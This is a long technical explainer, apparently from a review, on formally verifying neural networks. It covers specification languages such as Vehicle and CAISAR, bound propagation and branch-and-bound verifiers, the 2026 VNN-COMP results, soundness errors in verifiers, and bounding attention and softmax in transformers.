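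In a logic called DL2, the loss is zero for a true statement and grows as the statement gets further from being true. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and "and" becomes addition. Suppose the car's current reading is 2 metres and its previous one was 1 metre. The output y then has to satisfy −1.25 ≤ y + 3 ≤ 1.25, if we ignore the difference between < and ≤. The loss is

max(0, −1.25 − (y + 3)) + max(0, (y + 3) − 1.25).

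For y = −1, the loss is 0 + 0.75 = 0.75. If training moves the output to −1.5, the loss falls to 0.25, and at −2 the loss is zero.

A loss of zero here proves the property for only one pair of readings. Training, like testing, covers only some inputs, so it proves nothing about the rest. Training also balances this loss against the ordinary accuracy loss, so this loss may never reach zero even on the inputs covered.

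Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured how often such training succeeds. They trained image classifiers with several differentiable logics, then used Marabou, through Vehicle, to verify the same formula. For robustness on MNIST digits, their own logic led to verified robustness on an average of 46 percent of test cases, with a standard deviation of 23 points. DL2 reached about 10 percent at best, and the other logics and training without a formula all stayed at zero. An easier requirement, that a classifier for pictures of clothes should not confuse clothing with footwear, held for 97 percent of test cases with the new logic and 31 percent with DL2.

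One difficulty in designing a logic is choosing how "and" combines two losses. A logic can take the larger loss, but then the smaller one has no influence on training until it becomes the larger. DL2 avoids this by adding the losses, but then "A and A" has twice the loss of "A", although the two statements mean the same thing. Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem that no way of combining two losses has all the desired properties. Their logic uses a smooth approximation to the maximum, so both losses always influence training.

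The translation into a loss function can also go wrong. The 2024 draft by Daggitt and colleagues prints the loss function generated for the car, which multiplies the penalty for breaking the lower limit by a number that is zero whenever both readings are in the safe range. Those are exactly the cases where the limit matters, so the network could break it there without penalty. The mistake may be in the paper and not in the compiler. Training would not reveal such an error, but verifying the network afterwards would.

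### CAISAR and the edited network

CAISAR comes from CEA-List, a French research institute. Its language extends WhyML, which belongs to an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. One of its example specifications compares two networks, such as a network and a compressed copy of it. With new names, it looks like this:

```
goal similar_outputs:
  let original = Model.read_model "original.onnx" in
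  let small = Model.read_model "small.onnx" in
  let delta = (0.125:t) in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 5 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < 5 -> 0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
    .- delta .<= (original @@ x)[0] .- (small @@ x)[0] .<= delta
```

The `@@` operator runs a network on a list of inputs, and the dots mark operations on floating-point numbers. The specification requires that, for any five inputs between 0 and 1, the networks' first outputs differ by at most 0.125.

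CAISAR automates the workaround of merging networks into one ONNX file and also moves part of the specification into that file. Here it connects both networks to the same input and adds a node that subtracts one output from the other. The verifier then only has to check whether the combined network's output can leave the range from −0.125 to 0.125. This also works with verifiers that do not support the multi-network queries of VNN-LIB 2.0.

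The same technique can feed one network's output into another or do arithmetic on an input before a network receives it. It can also close the embedding gap, because the query can use feet or metres directly if the graph contains the normalisation. CAISAR can send the result to six tools that specialise in machine learning and three general-purpose logic solvers, so users can compare their answers for the same specification.

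Editing the graph can make properties harder to verify, as the CAISAR team found when it tested ten collision-avoidance properties. The verifier PyRAT proved six in normalised form but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the rest. The added nodes process numbers one at a time, whereas verifiers work best on large tensors. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten normalised properties but only seven of the edited ones, and crashed on the other three. Marabou failed on every edited property because it does not support an operator the technique needs.

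Vehicle avoids this drawback by rewriting the constraints and leaving the network unchanged, but its method requires the normalisation to be linear. In a case as simple as the car, an engineer could also manage without either language by adding the normalisation to the ONNX file as an extra layer and writing the query in metres. A new language is more useful when the same rule must also guide training or support a proof about a larger system, because several handwritten versions are difficult to keep consistent.

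### Claims that compare several runs

A hyperproperty is a claim that compares several runs of a system. Global robustness is one, and monotonicity is another. Regulators sometimes require, for instance, that a credit-risk score never fall when an applicant's debt rises. In Vehicle, an author can write this requirement as follows:

```
debt = 0
income = 1

@network
risk : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

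valid : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
valid x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

@property
monotone : Bool
monotone = forall x y .
  valid x and valid y and
  x ! income == y ! income and x ! debt <= y ! debt =>
  risk x ! 0 <= risk y ! 0
```

The variables `x` and `y` stand for two applicants with the same income, where `y` has at least as much debt as `x`. A violation is a pair of scores in the wrong order, so one applicant's score alone cannot violate the property.

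Fairness requirements often have this form too. One such requirement is that two applicants who differ only in sex receive the same score. A broader version, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar results. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that individual fairness limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, and is therefore a case of global robustness.

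That paper also proves that checking monotonicity is as hard as checking robustness in computational complexity, because adding a fixed number of nodes turns one problem into the other. In practice, comparing two runs is harder. Most methods copy the network for each run, which doubles the size of the problem, and bounding the copies separately loses the connection between them. For example, in the small network from the first section, Y = 0.3 − |X0 − X1|, Y ranges from −0.7 to 0.3 when both inputs range from 0 to 1, so separate bounds allow two outputs to differ by as much as 1. If the two runs' inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the true maximum difference between the outputs is 0.2.

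Fukuda and colleagues therefore compute bounds on the difference between each neuron's values in the two runs. When the bounds are too loose, their program considers positive and negative differences separately. It settled more of the 817 test problems than methods that split on the neurons of each run, but it is not guaranteed to settle every problem.

### What users have to trust

A proof that relies on Vehicle is only as reliable as the compiler and the verifier, because the theorem prover accepts the verifier's result without checking it. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that their translations into queries and loss functions preserve a specification's meaning. The proofs cover a formal model of the language, but the compiler is a separate Haskell program. The 2026 paper's proof for the export to theorem provers was done by hand and assumes that the type checker and other parts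 of the compiler are correct.

The CAISAR experiments show that tool errors are a practical concern. When run through its Python interface, Marabou returned counterexamples to three edited collision-avoidance properties that are true. A false proof would be much harder to notice than a false counterexample, although comparing several verifiers helps. Marabou can also produce proofs for a separate program to check, but Vehicle does not yet pass these proofs to the theorem prover.

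A verifier's limitations can also change the specification. One requirement in the vancomycin study was that the dose never be negative. A counterexample is a dose below zero, but Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so it would search for a dose of zero or less and could return a harmless dose of exactly zero. Sirman and colleagues therefore required every dose to be positive and added a small constant to the network's output. But when the concentration is already at the safe limit, the only safe dose is zero, which the altered network cannot give. To solve this, their proof treats doses below a small threshold as zero, so the device that delivers the drug would have to do the same.

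The monotonicity property above has the same problem. Two identical applicants have equal scores, and a search that does not distinguish "greater" from "greater or equal" would return them as a counterexample. To avoid this, the author would have to allow the score to fall by some small amount.

The proof about the car also depends on assumptions outside the compiler. It covers the `normalise` function in the specification, so the software in the car has to use the same function. Vehicle also treats the network as a function on real numbers, so the proof does not account for the rounding errors discussed in the previous section.

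### Properties that verifiers still cannot settle

Verifiers may fail to decide a property that a specification language can express. Every verifier that the CAISAR team tried on the 0.125 specification timed out, even though each network had only five inputs. Given an hour on a specification that fed one network's output into another, PyRAT and nnenum gave no answer, and Marabou's Python interface reported that the property was false.

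Vehicle does not let Marabou check more properties. Its compiler rejects a specification that multiplies two unknown quantities, as it does the alternating statements described in the previous section, and reports which part caused the problem. This helps because some specifications are more than 300 lines long. Verifiers exist for some non-linear properties, but as of 2026 they did not support VNN-LIB 2.0, which Daggitt and colleagues need to connect them to Vehicle.

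Both languages also work only if someone can state the requirement. For the car and the antibiotic, the rule comes from physics and pharmacology. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are rarely available in computer vision and natural language, so Vehicle is not easy to apply there.

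## How does a verifier answer a query, and how large a network can it handle?

Most verifiers compute bounds on a network's outputs and split the problem into smaller cases when those bounds are too loose. For the example network from the first section, Y = 0.3 − ReLU(X0 − X1) − ReLU(X1 − X0), both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at ε = 0.1, and the verifier has to rule out Y ≤ 0.

### Interval bounds

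Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps one range for each value. It computes the lowest possible value of a weighted sum by using the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. It swaps these limits to compute the highest possible value.

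In the example, X0 − X1 is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and X1 − X0 has the same range, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 0.2. Y is 0.3 minus the two ReLU outputs, so it is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This lower bound is correct, but it does not rule out a negative Y, so the verifier returns "unknown".

The method loses precision because it ignores that the two ReLUs can never both be positive. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example without any ReLUs. If x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, then (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) equals 2·x1 and lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the two brackets separately and gives −4 to 4. Errors of this kind compound from layer to layer, but the method takes little more computation than running the network.

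### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which lets it track how each value depends on the inputs. Let z = X0 − X1. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line joining its two end points, 0.5z + 0.1. The other ReLU receives −z, so its upper line is −0.5z + 0.1. The z terms cancel when CROWN adds the two lines, leaving 0.2. Y is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which proves the property.

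For a ReLU whose input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Every slope in this range gives a correct limit, but a bad choice makes the limit looser, and a good choice depends on the query. When the verifier is computing an upper limit on Y instead of a lower one, with slopes λ1 and λ2 for the two ReLUs, Y is at most 0.3 − (λ1 − λ2)z. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a limit of 0.5, while equal slopes give 0.3, the true maximum. A version called α-CROWN adjusts each neuron's slope in small steps, much as training adjusts weights.

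The lines happen to be exact for the lowest Y in this example, but in deeper networks they leave gaps that add up. Some approximations are tighter but take more computation, such as semidefinite programs, which also constrain products of neurons' values. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, argues that even these are often too loose. A formulation that closes the gap is NP-hard to solve, so Rosen uses a compromise between the two that often matches the exact answer. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines semidefinite bounds with CROWN. Without splitting the problem into cases, its bounds outperformed two strong verifiers that did split, on a set of networks for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

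### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound splits a query into smaller cases and bounds each until all are proved or one fails. In the example, a natural split is on the sign of X0 − X1. If X0 is at least as large as X1, then z lies between 0 and 0.2, so the first ReLU returns z and the second returns zero. Y is then at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. By symmetry, the other case gives the same bound. Interval bounds can therefore prove the property after the split, though they could not before.

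At ε = 0.2 the same split leads to the counterexample from the first section. When X0 is larger, Y equals 0.3 − (X0 − X1), which is lowest at the corner (0.7, 0.3).

The split helps only if the verifier applies the split's assumption everywhere. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that standard bound propagation handles each neuron separately. It could therefore record that z = X0 − X1 is not negative and still let X1 − X0 range from −0.2 to 0.2, and interval bounds would again give −0.1. An extension called β-CROWN solves this. When z is not negative, adding βz to a quantity cannot lower it if β is also not negative, so any upper limit on the sum is also an upper limit on the quantity. The second ReLU's input is −z. With β = 1, the sum −z + z is zero, so the input is at most zero and the ReLU must return zero.

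A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts both ranges at 0.5, interval bounds give Y ≥ 0.1 on each of the four smaller squares. Splitting inputs works well for a controller with five inputs. For an MNIST image, cutting every pixel's range in half would produce 2^784 boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on neurons.

The order in which a verifier examines cases affects how soon it finds a counterexample. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, work through a small network with two hidden layers. They give each case a score that is positive if the bounds prove the property. The whole problem scores −2.1, but the counterexample that the bounds suggest is a false alarm. The first split gives two cases, which score −2 and −1.8 and also produce false alarms. Splitting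 both gives four cases. Two score 0.4, so the property is proved for them, one produces another false alarm, and one contains a real counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues' program splits the case with the lower score first and needs two fewer calculations. Across 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gains came mainly on queries that have a counterexample, because when the property is true, the program has to settle every case regardless of order.

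While splitting, a verifier can also search for actual inputs that give a low Y. Many verifiers begin with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that lowers Y and pulls it back when it leaves the perturbation set. Any value of Y found this way is an upper limit on the lowest Y. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attack with an optimisation problem that represents each ReLU exactly. Solving this problem gives much lower values of Y than the attack does, so the upper and lower limits meet sooner.

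### Exact methods and their cost

Some verifiers translate the network into logical or arithmetical constraints and pass them to a solver. An SMT solver, a general-purpose program for logical formulas, treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases, one where the input is positive and the ReLU returns it, and one where the ReLU returns zero. The solver tries combinations of choices and uses linear arithmetic to reject impossible ones. The verifier NeuralSAT also records the combinations it has rejected so it never explores them again. In the example, it could record that X0 − X1 and X1 − X0 are never both positive.

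Mixed-integer programming represents the same choice by a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. If r is the first ReLU's output in the example, the constraints are:

- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z
- r ≤ 0.2a
- r ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a)

The constraints force r to be zero when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. The solver then minimises Y over all inputs and switches, and the minimum is 0.1. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the largest r the constraints allow would be 0.5z + 0.1. This is CROWN's upper line, so linear bounds can be seen as the mixed-integer problem with the switches relaxed.

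These methods are complete, but Zhang and colleagues note that they are too slow for large networks. Bound propagation without splitting is fast but leaves some queries unsettled. Branch and bound over ReLUs is also complete in principle, because a network whose ReLUs are all fixed is linear and easy to solve exactly, but it may run out of time or memory before settling the query.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but a network can encode 3-SAT, a hard logic problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three alternatives. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 when it is true. A network can sum one such ReLU per clause and use a few others to reject inputs strictly between 0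 and 1. An input that makes the sum zero then solves the logic problem. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be, or how long a particular query will take. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows 2^300 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. When researchers first verified these networks, some queries took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

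### The 2026 competition

That competition, VNN-COMP, took place in Lisbon in July 2026. The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented computers of equal cost, most of which had a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory. Ladner and colleagues report results for 24 benchmarks (sets of related queries) in the regular track and six in the extended track. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so large benchmarks did not outweigh small ones.

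α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound, and computes bounds for many cases at once on the GPU. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94 percent. It also settled all 245 queries in the extended track, including queries about monotonicity and about pairs of networks that only VNN-LIB 2.0 can express. The table gives its results on some of the regular benchmarks.

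| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counter-examples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
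| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |

The total is as high as 94 percent in large part because one benchmark contributed 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of photographs with 100 and 200 classes, the benchmark proposers removed every query that basic CROWN could prove, so the verifier settled a smaller share than it would have on randomly chosen images.

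SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how many of the competition's queries are easy. It runs an attack, then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It settled 46 percent of all regular queries and 99 percent of those about malware, but proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Its results may also be closer than the leading tools' to what an ordinary user can expect, since those tools are hard to configure and their developers chose the settings for the competition.

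*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition, held in 2025, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks and used the same hardware and points per query. The verifiers ranked in the order α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The two years' total scores are not comparable because the benchmarks changed.

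### Why parameter count misleads

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it. Some of these queries let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 numbers in the image change. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, yet no tool proved any of their 45 queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, which therefore cannot be proved, and the other nine remain unresolved.

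The number of ReLUs the verifier cannot decide in advance matters more than the number of weights. If a ReLU's input is positive throughout the perturbation set, or negative throughout, the ReLU behaves like a linear function and the verifier loses no precision. Changing one pixel slightly moves most neurons very little, so few of them cross zero. The Relusplitter benchmark separates this effect from the size of the input or perturbation by rewriting a network as another that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, while PyRAT settled 78 percent and a newer tool, Bright, settled 68 percent.

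The number of inputs can also matter more than the number of weights. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled every query about them. With so few inputs, it is practical for a verifier to split the input square into small pieces, regardless of the network's internal structure.

The size of the perturbation set is easy to overlook in a list of results. One benchmark tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object when the camera moves. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and three tools settled 99 of the 100 queries. But the camera movements it tests, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, are far smaller than those of any real robot.

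Loose bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared ordinary CROWN with a variant that uses interval bounds in some of the middle layers. For MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, the largest difference between the two methods' bounds was almost zero, 5.6 and 792, respectively. All the bounds were sound, but one that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove which class scores highest.

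Training can make a network easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds and adjusts the weights to tighten them. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The following table shows the four that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. A distance of 2/255 means each colour value can change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

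| Network and distance | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wider network is slightly more accurate, but the verifier proves it robust on fewer images. It may not be less robust, because if the property held for every query that timed out, the wider network would be robust on about 75 percent of images, more than the narrower network could reach. At 8/255, fewer queries time out even though the perturbation set is larger, probably because training for the larger distance produces a network with simpler behaviour, though it also greatly reduces accuracy.

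Across all six networks, 5 percent of the 60,000 queries timed out. The competition benchmark drawn from them includes a high proportion of the hardest queries, and α,β-CROWN settled 63 percent of it. Vision transformers are harder still. α,β-CROWN settled 61.5 percent of the competition's vision transformer queries, even though those networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

### Spreading the work over several GPUs

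Bound propagation on a GPU requires holding the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds in memory at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore adapted two techniques used to train large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN. They ran their experiments on two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and calculations between the GPUs. The largest network tested has 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or about 1.07 billion weights. On this network, tensor parallelism reduced the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The experiment measured memory use for incomplete bounds, and even 26.8 gigabytes would have fitted on one of these GPUs. On deeper networks, tensor parallelism is the variant that loosened the bounds by up to 792, because exact limits for the middle layers would require more communication between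 the GPUs.

Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs. Each GPU assembles a layer's complete weights just before using them and discards them afterwards, so the bounds are the same as on a single GPU. On wide networks with four or eight layers, peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent.

The saving disappears once the verifier optimises slopes and splits the problem into cases. α-CROWN keeps separate slopes for different neurons, output conditions and cases. For an MNIST network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights made no useful difference. The largest network on which Vorobyov and Ilyushin report proving a property was a CIFAR-100 classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights. Each of the two GPUs used slightly more memory than a single GPU had needed, and the initial bounds were tight enough to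 prove the property without splitting. They conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. So far, using more GPUs has not made branch and bound work on much larger networks.

### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug can make one report a false property as proved. Competitions often miss these errors because the organisers usually do not know the right answer, and they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some benchmark creators therefore plant counterexamples in their benchmarks.

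SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains hidden counterexamples that are hard for ordinary attacks to find. Of its 60 queries in 2026, Vibecheck proved 14 and found counterexamples for 39, with no penalties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved 14 and found 45 counterexamples, but received a penalty on the remaining query. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. PyRAT found only seven counterexamples but left the rest unsettled, as a sound verifier should when its search fails.

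The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the logic problems described above. Its creator generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answer to each query is known. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple had 14 penalties and CORA had one.

The organisers penalise missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes many of them to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

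Some tools in the competition also return "unsatisfiable" without a proof. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes the resulting answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited it with 204 such answers, and it earned a perfect score on the lattice networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while the next best tool settled 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all queries with counterexamples, so it offers little evidence that ACT's answers were sound.

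Rounding is another source of false proofs, since verifiers also compute their bounds in finite precision. A verifier can keep the true value within its bounds by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers guarantee this on ordinary processors but not on GPUs. In *Azkaban*, Baluta (2026) found the problem in protocols that let a company prove a property of its model while keeping the weights secret. The cryptography uses coarse arithmetic that makes rounding errors larger, and earlier protocols did not account for them. Baluta's system computes intervals that remain sound in this arithmetic.

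Developers can catch some bugs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every neuron's value lies within the limits the verifier computed. ACT includes such a test. A value outside the limits proves that the verifier is wrong, but the test covers only the sampled inputs. A stronger safeguard would be to require every tool that answers "unsatisfiable" to supply a proof of that answer, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. A separate program could then check the proof, and users would need to trust only that program, not the whole verifier.

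## How far does verification reach into transformers?

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify than the networks in the previous section. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, so linear bounds lose precision only at the nonlinear functions between layers. A transformer also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, and linear bounds lose precision there too.

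### Self-attention

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and its self-attention layers let the tokens exchange information. Each layer multiplies a token's list by three fixed matrices to produce three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. It then computes each token i's score for each token j by multiplying the matching entries of i's query and j's key, adding the products, and dividing the sum by a constant.

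The softmax function turns token i's scores s1, …, sK into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sj) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sK))

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the layer's output for token i is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. Most transformers run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, then pass the results through ordinary layers before the next round of attention.

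When the input can vary, the query and the key both vary, so every score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. The layer later multiplies uncertain attention weights by uncertain values. Softmax adds a different difficulty because raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard way to handle both products and softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes how the method encloses each product between two planes and splits softmax into an exponential, a reciprocal and one more product, so that linear bounds can pass through the whole network. In 2021, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues improved the method's speed and precision with zonotopes, shapes that record which values depend on the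 same part of the input. Exact verification exists for transformers that replace softmax with a simpler function called sparsemax, but it scales less well.

### Bounding a product

Suppose q lies between qL and qU, and k lies between kL and kU. Neither q − qL nor kU − k can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives an upper limit on qk:

qk ≤ kU·q + qL·k − qL·kU

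The same argument with qU − q and k − kL gives another:

qk ≤ kL·q + qU·k − qU·kL

Both right-hand sides are planes, so a verifier can propagate them like any other linear bound. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1, and each is loose where the other is tight. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, which k − q + 1 matches exactly, while q − k + 1 gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the planes' values are reversed.

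Shi and colleagues always use the plane that gives q − k + 1 in this example. Taking the lower of the two planes at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound has a crease, so it isn't linear. If a verifier carried both planes forward for every product, the number of combinations to track would grow exponentially.

BuFFeT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, turns this into a problem that existing verifiers can handle. The lower of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). As the previous section explained, the line λz never rises above ReLU(z) for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with this line therefore gives a plane, (1 − λ)a + λb, that is a valid upper limit for every such λ. In the example, the plane is 1 + (1 − 2λ)(q − k). Slopes of 0 and 1 give the two original planes, which are off by 4 at their worst corners, while a slope of 0.5 gives a flat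 plane at height 1 that is off by at most 2.

The flat plane is not always the best choice. Every slope gives a plane that lies on average exactly 1 above the product over the square, so the best slope depends on which corner matters for the query.

The faster version of BuFFeT, r-BuFFeT, sets each slope to 0 or 1 with a rule from ReLU verification that compares how far a − b can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. These two distances are always equal if the verifier has only separate ranges for q and k, as in the formulas Liu and colleagues give. The rule can therefore distinguish between the planes only if the program has tighter limits on a − b. The slower version, o-BuFFeT, optimises all the slopes together, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs, to raise the lower limit on the margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. It stops once this limit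 is positive.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, half of them for film reviews and half for Yelp reviews. The other two were copies of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each of 140 tasks per model, the program searched for the largest distance one word's embedding could move without changing the verdict. Few of the embeddings within that distance belong to real words.

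With one layer, all the methods certified similar distances. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified distances up to 1.8 times those of the older planes, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. o-BuFFeT did worse than the older planes on only one of the 1,400 tasks. The next table gives the average time per task for the film-review models, in seconds on two GPUs.

| Model | Older planes | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
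|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.7 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 973.5 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281.1 |

A separate test on the three-layer film-review model kept the distance fixed and compared the lower limits on the margin. o-BuFFeT improved the limit by only 0.5 percent on average, a tighter treatment of softmax by 1.2 percent, and the two together by 1.6 percent. Better planes for products therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, at least on that model.

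### Bounding softmax

When a verifier reaches a softmax, it usually has a separate range for each score and a coefficient for each attention weight, which summarises how the values and later layers use that weight. It must then find the lowest possible sum of the weights multiplied by their coefficients. Most verifiers lose precision because they enclose softmax in a simpler shape before applying the coefficients. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the minimum exactly.

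Their proof starts by fixing all the scores but one. If y is the exponential of the remaining score and c is its coefficient, the sum has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), where A and D do not depend on y. Its slope has the same sign for every y, so moving y to one end of its range never raises the sum. Repeating this for each score shows that the minimum occurs at a corner of the box of scores.

A box with K scores has 2^K corners, but the verifier has to check only K + 1 of them. The minimum occurs when tokens with coefficients below the minimum value have their highest scores and tokens with larger coefficients have their lowest, since this moves weight towards the tokens with small coefficients. If the tokens are sorted by increasing coefficient, the minimizing corner therefore sets the first m scores to their highest values and the rest to their lowest, for some m from 0 to K.

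With two tokens, coefficients 0 and 1, and both scores between 0 and 1, there are three candidates:

- m = 0: both scores are 0, and the sum is 1/2.
- m = 1: the scores are 1 and 0, and the sum is 1/(1 + e), about 0.27.
- m = 2: both scores are 1, and the sum is 1/2 again.

The minimum is about 0.27. For two tokens, bounding each weight separately gives the same answer, but the answers differ if we add a third token with coefficient 1 and the same score range. The second and third weights can each fall to 1/(1 + 2e), about 0.16, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound of 0.31 on their sum. But the second weight is that low only when the third token's score is at its highest. The true minimum of the sum is 2/(2 + e), about 0.42. For 49 tokens, the method checks 50 candidates instead of more than 500 trillion corners.

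Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this calculation to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. These classifiers split each MNIST digit into patches and treat each patch as a token. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each method certified.

| Task | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
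| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large when the network only has to distinguish 0 from 1. With ten classes, the correct class's score must exceed nine others for every allowed input, and about 99 percent of images remain uncertified at ε = 0.03. Some of these images may have counterexamples, so this figure does not measure how loose the bounds are.

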